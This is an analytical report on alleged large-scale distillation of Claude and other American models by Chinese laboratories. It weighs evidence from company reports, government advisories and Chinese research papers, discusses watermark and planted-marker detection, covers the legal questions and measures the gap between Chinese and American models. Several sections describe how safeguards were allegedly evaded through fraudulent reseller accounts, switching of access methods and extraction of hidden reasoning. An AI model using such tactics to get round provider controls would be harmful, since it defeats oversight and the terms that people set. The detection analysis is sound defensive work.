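Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. It did not say how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0 and 0.2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for pretraining Moonshot's model of the same name.

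Lambert assumes much longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding agents, and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at most about 1 per cent of a 35-trillion-token corpus, too little to have supplied a model's general knowledge. Any large effect must therefore have come in post-training, where the data sets are much smaller. Olmo 3, for example, used 20 billion tokens of example answers for the supervised part of that stage.

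The three laboratories' shares of the total also differ widely. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 26 billion tokens, more than the whole Olmo 3 set. Moonshot's 3.4 million come to 6.8 billion, and DeepSeek's 150,000 to 0.3 billion. Lambert expects DeepSeek's exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model. They are 150 times as many as the examples that sharply raised Qwen's mathematics scores, but DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain from that kind of example. They would have covered less than 3 per cent of the attempts in a run like R1-Zero's, though they would have been enough to train a grader.

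The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the number of useful examples. An agent that takes 50 steps to fix a program may produce 50 exchanges but only one complete record, and a laboratory may discard most of what it collects. Anthropic's count also leaves out any traffic the company failed to detect and all traffic to other companies' models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on the laboratories but acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much capability a campaign adds.

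In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that a typical set of example answers covers around a million prompts. He thinks these sets help most when a model is learning a new subject, such as research-level physics. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and developers of open models have had trouble updating their methods to use the newest models as teachers. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning.

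### Hard cases

Distillation here means training one model on the outputs of another, which excludes some methods that are called distillation. In *Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026), a strong model solves practice problems and writes notes on its methods, and a weaker model looks them up while it works. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score of Qwen3.5-27B on four tasks from 0.730 to 0.800. This is not distillation in this sense because the weaker model's parameters never change, and the gain disappears if the notes are removed.

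Training on human-written examples is also outside the definition, because no model's behaviour passes to another. The Zyphra researcher describes American laboratories as distilling from people, since they pay experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The training step is the same, and a laboratory could replace model outputs with human-written examples at a higher price.

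Web text is harder to classify. DeepSeek reported that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This was distillation in the technical sense, because V3 trained on another model's outputs. But other people had chosen the questions and posted the answers, and any laboratory that collects recent web pages will pick up some of the same text. It would be misleading to equate this with a laboratory sending millions of chosen prompts to a rival's model, although both can leave similar traces, such as a model often calling itself ChatGPT.

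A laboratory that distils its own model uses the same technique but gains nothing from outside. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes teaching V3 to reason with outputs from an early R1-series model. According to DeepSeek's model card, V4 combines several in-house specialist models through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and is corrected using the teachers' probabilities. Anthropic calls distilling one's own models routine and legitimate. The teacher's origin still matters, because a laboratory that trained its teacher on a rival's outputs could pass some of what the teacher learned to every later model.

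American companies that build products on Chinese open weights are not distilling either, since they start from the parameters themselves. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. That is distillation, and it was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way. Sequoia, a venture capital firm with an interest in American start-ups, points out that abilities Chinese laboratories allegedly took from American models could return to the United States through such distillation. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude, Inkling may have too, even if nobody at Thinking Machines ever sent Claude a prompt.

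## Evidence that a model was distilled, and how strong it is

An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that somebody collected a model's outputs in bulk, that a particular laboratory was behind it, and that the laboratory's own model improved as a result. The company whose model answered the requests has records of the collection, which may help identify the customer. Proving the improvement would require comparing two versions of the accused laboratory's model, one trained with the outputs and one without, and only that laboratory could do this.

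### What the American companies have published

Anthropic has published the most on this. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. In late June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five. The last column below divides each total by the length of the period, assuming that the first two campaigns ran for all three months.

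| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi, the phone maker | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

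These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which laboratory was most active. DeepSeek sent more than three times as many exchanges a day as Moonshot, although its total is about half as large. Anthropic gives no new total for MiniMax, to which it had attributed 13 million exchanges in February, or for SenseTime, which it says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

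Many of these exchanges may never have become training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests and saved at least some of the results. Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected.

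Even so, the September totals make a large effect more plausible than the February ones did. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, as assumed in the previous section, Alibaba's traffic would come to about 300 billion tokens. Even if Alibaba kept only a tenth of that for training, it would have more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3.

The number of exchanges per account does not prove distillation either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A programmer whose coding agent takes 50 steps per task would reach that number in 17 tasks. The content of the exchanges is better evidence. Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Ordinary customers have little reason to do that at such a scale.

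OpenAI's public allegations are less detailed. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same article says that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Google has described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Alibaba would have sent that many queries in under an hour at its alleged peak rate.

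Outsiders cannot check any of these totals. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address used in a dating-app fraud, which anyone can investigate, but gives no such details for the seven laboratories. It says MiniMax collected conversations through a shell company that resold access to American models, but does not name the company, so nobody can look up its owners. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold these details, since publishing them would help the laboratories avoid detection, but it could still let an independent auditor examine the records in private.

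### Linking the accounts to a laboratory

Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, Chinese laboratories generally reach it through resellers. The resellers open many accounts under false identities and spread their customers' requests across them, so a company that detects the traffic sees the reseller first and has to work out who is behind it. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them.

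Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. In February it listed the evidence as network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure details, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also relied on timing, because the traffic fitted the company's published product plans and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

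If the matches to staff are right, people at these laboratories used Claude. A match alone would not show that the company had organised the use, because engineers everywhere use coding assistants, but private use could hardly produce millions of repetitive prompts. The timing is weaker evidence, because many customers switch to a new model the day it comes out.

Because some laboratories use the same resellers, the number of exchanges attributed to each is less certain than the combined total. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If it attributed some of this traffic to the wrong laboratory, the individual counts might be off by millions of exchanges, but the total would be unchanged.

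The best evidence may come from the laboratories' own use of Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. In such sessions Anthropic could have seen the code that turned Claude's answers into training data. That would explain how it can claim that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on those answers, but Anthropic has not said what the claim is based on and has published none of the code.

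Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports American chip controls. In its February report, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because rapid Chinese progress would otherwise look like evidence that they had failed. Anthropic therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much the laboratories gained, but much less reason to invent the traffic. In its September report, it admits that several laboratories got past its defences and obtained reasoning it had tried to hide, which is embarrassing for a company that sells secure products.

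### What the US government adds

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, made that accusation against Chinese firms. A State Department cable then told American diplomats to raise the matter abroad. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three laboratories that Anthropic had named in February.

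The US government's most specific accusation was about Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July. Within days, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable", Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claim.

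A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV disputed the accusation, saying that K3 was already in internal testing in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil. Even if this anonymous claim is true, Moonshot could have continued post-training until July.

A better reason for caution is that Anthropic, the company best placed to confirm the accusation, did not do so in its September report, the most detailed it has published. The report's account of Moonshot describes traffic that went mostly to Opus, a less capable line of models, and does not mention Fable. Anthropic says only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or its Mythos-class models, and the only laboratory it describes as trying to use Fable is Z.ai, which gave up. The government may have had other information, or Moonshot may have used Fable in ways Anthropic did not detect.

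On 8 September the NSA published an advisory with the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models each had targeted. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

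Part of the advisory repeats evidence that Anthropic had already published. Anthropic's account and the advisory both include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, the resellers with tens of thousands of accounts, and the requests for a model to imagine its own reasoning. The agencies must also have had other sources, since Anthropic has not accused StepFun and the advisory covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

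According to SecureWorld, the agencies behind the advisory say that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and that its targets included Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of GPT-4. DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025, before any of these models except the older versions of GPT-4 came out. The newer models could have helped DeepSeek with later versions of V3 and R1, but not with the original versions that caused the stir over its training costs.

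The agencies say that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies claim only that the government likely knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. SecureWorld adds that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state coordinated them.

### The replies from China

Moonshot denied the accusation about K3 and credited the model to its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The published design supports the claim of innovation, since K3 uses its parameters unusually efficiently. But a laboratory can design its own model and still use a rival's answers in post-training, so the innovations do not show that the accusation is false. Moonshot could support its denial by describing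 where K3's post-training data came from, or by letting an outside examiner see it.

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence either way, because companies facing possible sanctions often avoid public comment.

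The Chinese government has responded on their behalf. According to PC Gamer, its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander" and said that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Commerce Ministry said the allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). China has also accused the US government of AI "hegemonism" and said that American firms have engaged in similar practices.

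Chinese officials took a different position in private, according to an unnamed American official quoted in a Reuters investigation of 17 November, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, the American official said, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Calling distillation standard does not amount to denying that it happened. Another unnamed source in the investigation said Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some of them think the question applies to them.

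Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' requests to Claude, which would mean they sent Chinese users' data to an American company. Anthropic says that this data included camera footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu, from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The Chinese government could test this accusation more easily than anyone else. Chinese law restricts exports of personal data, so regulators would have grounds to inspect the laboratories' servers. A published finding would be much stronger evidence than the denials so far.

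Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. In 2025 the company settled, for $1.5 billion, a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how, after the February report, commentators pointed to other accusations over how it collects data, including a case about scraping Reddit. This is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it is not evidence about whether the Chinese laboratories did what the company says. Pointing out that everyone distils is also no defence, because Anthropic calls the technique itself legitimate and accuses the laboratories of using false identities to train on its model against its terms.

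### What Chinese researchers have written

Chinese researchers have also described distilling American models in their own papers. This evidence does not depend on an accuser's private records, and the authors had no obvious reason to make it up. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Many of these are background material, so the figure is not a count of 300 cases. NDTV gives three examples from research papers:

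- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result.
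- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used them to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

These papers show that the named researchers collected outputs and trained models on them. They do not show how the researchers got access, or that any laboratory's flagship model gained from the practice. The data sets are far smaller than the traffic Anthropic alleges. Alibaba's paper comes closest to the accusations, because in it an accused company describes an organised process for improving its own family of models.

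An earlier Reuters review found more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers linked to China's military or defence industry used American models in this way. The US-based Jamestown Foundation had compiled many of them. In one, a military intelligence unit in Beijing had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. In another, researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a system that sorts social media posts, according to Military Times. These researchers were building small specialised tools, so their work is evidence of how easily the outputs of American models reach the Chinese military, but weak evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot trains its models.

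The government documents encourage distillation for industry but contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026, eight government agencies published guidance that supports distillation as a way to make models cheaper to run in factories.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped the leading Chinese laboratories. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. All three spoke anonymously. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it has not published the experiments. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*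 (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly held up its next model. This is indirect evidence that Z.ai had benefited from American outputs.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Soon after K3's launch, a screenshot circulated in which the model called itself Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. A model names itself in whatever way its training text and instructions make most likely, so these answers don't reliably show where K3 came from.

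As the previous section noted, a model can also pick up another assistant's name from ordinary web pages. How much the name tells an outsider therefore depends on how often it would appear without deliberate distillation. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

Odds of distillation after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the laboratory distilled ÷ chance of the sign if it did not)

The table uses invented numbers. The last two columns show how likely distillation is after the model calls itself Claude, for observers who had put the chance at 50 per cent and 20 per cent beforehand.

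| Situation | Sign appears if distilled | Sign appears if not | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI text on the web | 60% | 3% | 95% | 83% |
| Much AI text on the web | 60% | 30% | 67% | 33% |
| Much AI text on the web, and distillers delete the name | 20% | 30% | 40% | 14% |

In the first row the name is strong evidence of distillation, and in the second it only doubles the odds. In the third it counts slightly against distillation, because a laboratory that deliberately copied Claude would have used a simple text search to remove the name. The second row is probably closest to the situation in 2026, though nobody has measured these probabilities for Chinese laboratories.

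How often a model calls itself Claude is more informative than whether it ever does. If K3 did so far more often than other models trained on web text of the same age, contamination of that text would be a poor explanation. Greenblatt's finding that K3 does so a significant share of the time is therefore better evidence than the screenshot.

His test also came before Moonshot published K3's weights, so he must have used K3 through an online service. Anthropic says that Moonshot was secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude in these months. If so, some of the answers signed "Claude" may have come from Claude. That would mean Moonshot misled its customers, but those answers would not be evidence of how it trained K3. Software built for Claude can also include that name in its instructions to the model. Now that the weights are public, researchers can avoid both problems by running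 K3 on their own machines with no instructions.

Another test compares two models' answers for shared wording, habits and mistakes. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of distillation than shared correct answers, since all good models should give the same correct answers. But both models may have learned a mistake from the same web page, so testers have to measure how often unrelated models share it too. Testing more pairs also makes a false match more likely. If a test wrongly reports a match for 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, comparing ten Chinese models with five American ones, or 50 pairs, gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match even if no laboratory distilled anything.

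Even a true match with Claude would not show which developer had trained on Claude's answers. A laboratory could have trained on an open-weight model whose developer had used those answers, and its model would then resemble Claude even though the laboratory had broken no rule.

### Watermarks and planted markers

An American company could get better evidence by marking its outputs before anyone copies them, for example with a statistical watermark. As the model writes, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which make up about 50 per cent of ordinary text. A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint version of the preference, so its own writing contains a slightly higher share of them.

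If the student's share is 51 per cent, a sample of 1,000 tokens is too small to be useful, because a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text would reach that share by chance about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 tokens, that would happen less than once in a billion tries. If the watermark covered only a small part of the student's training data and raised the share to just 50.1 per cent, the tester would need 10 million tokens for the same certainty. Generating that many is affordable, especially with open-weight models, which the tester can run without the laboratory's help.

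These error rates assume that each token is an independent draw, but real language contains stock phrases and repetitions. A tester would therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on models that certainly never saw the watermark, and use that rate instead. If Claude marked all its output in the same way, the watermark would also reach innocent laboratories through web pages. A company could avoid this by using a different key for each group of suspicious accounts, and a match with one of those keys would be hard to explain by chance or by web text.

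A planted marker is a specific oddity, such as an invented fact, that the company puts only in answers to suspected accounts. Finding one in another model's output would be strong evidence of distillation. If a model that had not been trained on those answers had a one in a thousand chance of reproducing each of three unrelated markers, its chance of reproducing all three would be one in a billion. The main weakness is that the student may not learn the markers, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence against distillation. The students in the hidden-trigger experiments, for example, learned little of the hidden behaviour from text alone.

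Planted facts could also mislead innocent people. If Moonshot was passing its customers' requests to Claude, the customers would have received the false statements. Harmless quirks of style would be safer, but more of them would be needed.

Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions a watermark or planted marker among its evidence. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory recommends that companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by varying the style or reducing the depth of reasoning. This is meant to make the answers less useful for training, but companies may unknowingly give legitimate heavy users worse answers. The same variations could serve as markers if a company gave each group of accounts a different one. To convince outsiders, the company could publish an encrypted list of its markers before the suspected model came out and reveal the key afterwards,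 which would prove that it had not chosen the markers to fit the result.

### Whether distillation is illegal

Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal, so any legal case would depend on how a laboratory got the outputs or what it agreed to. Breach of contract is the simplest argument, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to train competing models. But a laboratory that used a reseller may never have accepted the terms in its own name. Anthropic would have to prove in court who was behind the accounts, and then collect damages from a company with most of its assets in China.

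A trade secret claim is more doubtful. American law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it allows competitors to study a product they obtained honestly. Claude's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because Anthropic sells them to anyone in the countries it serves. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because Anthropic takes steps to protect it and using a false identity to get it is hardly honest. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets. Copyright is unlikely to help, because American law requires a human author.

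Fraud is the strongest ground for a legal case. Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better than trade secret law because the laboratories allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Anthropic says that resellers also used stolen payment cards and stolen keys to other customers' accounts, which would be criminal whatever the buyer did with the model's answers. But the reseller would often have committed these crimes, so prosecutors would need to show that the laboratory knew about them or took part.

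Some of those who want tougher action acknowledge gaps in the law. The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) lists model extraction under the heading "What China Must Steal", but says it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that existing law does not always cover such conduct "cleanly". It wants Congress to direct the Commerce and Justice Departments to treat extraction as industrial espionage. An expert from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already asked Congress in May 2025 to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a company's terms.

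According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits when it made its accusations in February. A lawsuit would be useful to outsiders even if Anthropic never collected money, because Anthropic would have to produce its records and the laboratory could challenge them.

The Commerce Department can, without going to court, put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to that company. The department must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The department could use the same standard to list the other laboratories over distillation, and it would not have to publish the records behind the accusation.

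## How much each source matters: what happens when one is cut off

A Chinese laboratory relies on a source of capability if its models would be weaker, or would arrive later, without that source. A laboratory that trains on rented chips in Malaysia but has enough spare chips at home to take over the run does not rely much on the rented chips. Nobody can observe how a laboratory would have done without a source it had, so the closest evidence comes from times when a supply stopped, and from measurements of how far Chinese models trailed American ones before and after.

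### Why shares mislead

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. That would make Chinese AI one-third reliant on smuggling only if nothing could replace those chips and every chip contributed equally to progress.

Even on those assumptions, losing several sources at once would have a larger effect than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose that a country with half the compute takes twice as long to do the same work. On ChinaTalk's April 2026 counts, China's AI work would then take 19 per cent longer without the smuggled chips, 19 per cent longer without the lawfully bought foreign chips, and 56 per cent longer without the rented ones. These increases sum to 94 per cent, but losing all three sources together would add 214 per cent, because each loss adds more time when less compute remains.

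A company that loses one supply looks for another, and the damage is the higher price, the delay and any difference in quality. But some inputs have no substitute. Huawei needs both logic dies and high-bandwidth memory for every 910C, so losing either would stop production. Saying that Huawei relies 50 per cent on each would be meaningless.

Distillation and compute can partly substitute for each other. The distillation experiments showed that a few chip-hours of training on another model's reasoning traces can replace a very large amount of trial and error. A laboratory that loses either compute or access to American models' outputs therefore depends more on the other, so blocking both should do more damage than the two separate effects added together.

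A shortage of chips can also make it harder to recruit researchers, an effect that chip counts don't capture. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories struggle to recruit researchers working in the United States, partly because scarce compute leaves less room to try new ideas and pay is about an eighth of the American level. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

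### Measuring the gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models on a scale that stays fixed over the years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

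The gap at release is therefore smaller than the gap on an average day. For a single laboratory:

Average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

If a laboratory releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind the frontier at release, the laboratory is five months behind on average. If it released one only every 12 months, its average lag would be eight months, even if each model were still two months behind at release.

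Published figures also differ because they compare different groups. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that open models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026, while an earlier version of that comparison gave three months. People use these figures interchangeably because most of the best open models are Chinese, but the second comparison leaves out closed Chinese models.

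Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites two more estimates of the gap. It attributes the first, "three to six months" in September 2026, to Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's actual result as 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The second estimate, from Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This compares two particular models and is not a national gap, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later and scored higher. The nine months in the first article's headline is a forecast of what tighter restrictions might do.

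The US government's figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) borrows a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the gap looked like two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

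Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, close to the American models, because all of them were near the maximum. On PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench is private, so laboratories could not have trained on its answers.

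The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that a private index showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and later published figures less flattering to American companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched a model from February on cybersecurity tasks.

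Gaps in points or per cent are much harder to interpret. In late November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent. A few days later, the same models scored 337 and 368 on Raschka's scale, a gap of 8 per cent. Percentages depend on where a scale starts, so gaps measured on different scales cannot sensibly be compared. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, while *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the 6 per cent that Bloomberg Intelligence measured in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3 per cent.

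Artificial Analysis also changes its tests. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Its score later fell to 47 because of the new tests; the model had not changed. The gap also depends partly on how the American model is set up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One step lower, it ties with its American rivals at 62.

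### The gap across 2025 and 2026

The table follows the gap through the two years. Only rows from the same source are directly comparable.

| Date | Chinese model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 2 index points | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese model to date | 9 index points | Epoch AI |
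| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The gap widened in the second half of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese score stayed at about 145 from July to December, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, so by December the lag was about eight months.

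The gap between Chinese and US AI then narrowed until the middle of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found the same trend in its own tests. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Axios responded to Kimi K3's launch in July with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model ranked third in the world that month, but new American releases had pushed it to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its strengths were also uneven. A joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cybersecurity tasks.

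Extending a trend line is no safer than trusting one launch. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that the shrinking gap on one popular index would reach zero on that date if the trend continued. Raschka happened to measure the gap that day, and it was 93 days. Dborin had expected the line to mislead, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

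A narrow gap can also have different causes at different times. Lambert argues that DeepSeek came close with R1 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies, and that Moonshot came close with K3 by improving data, algorithms and design together, with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

### After the H20 cut of April 2025

The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025. This is the clearest interruption of the period because a large source ended on a known date and never resumed.

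Companies found other supplies. Chinese customers had been buying roughly 56,000 H100e of H20s every three months. Smugglers reportedly brought in about 44,000 H100e between April and July, which replaced most of the lost processing power but only about a tenth of the lost memory bandwidth. Both figures overstate how much smuggling made up for the cut, because some of it would have happened anyway. The INF Tech and Tencent rentals also became public later that year, but neither company has said that the H20 cut was the reason.

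The widening gap in the second half of 2025 fits a delayed effect, since a model released in July would have used chips bought months before. But three facts weaken that explanation:

- Because the H20 is weak at pretraining, losing it should have hurt the ability to serve users more than the ability to train a better model, and Epoch AI's index does not measure how many people a company can serve.
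- The cut stopped new deliveries but left about 1.5 million H20s in China, so the laboratories lost growth and kept what they had.
- The gap narrowed again in early 2026 although H20 sales had not resumed.

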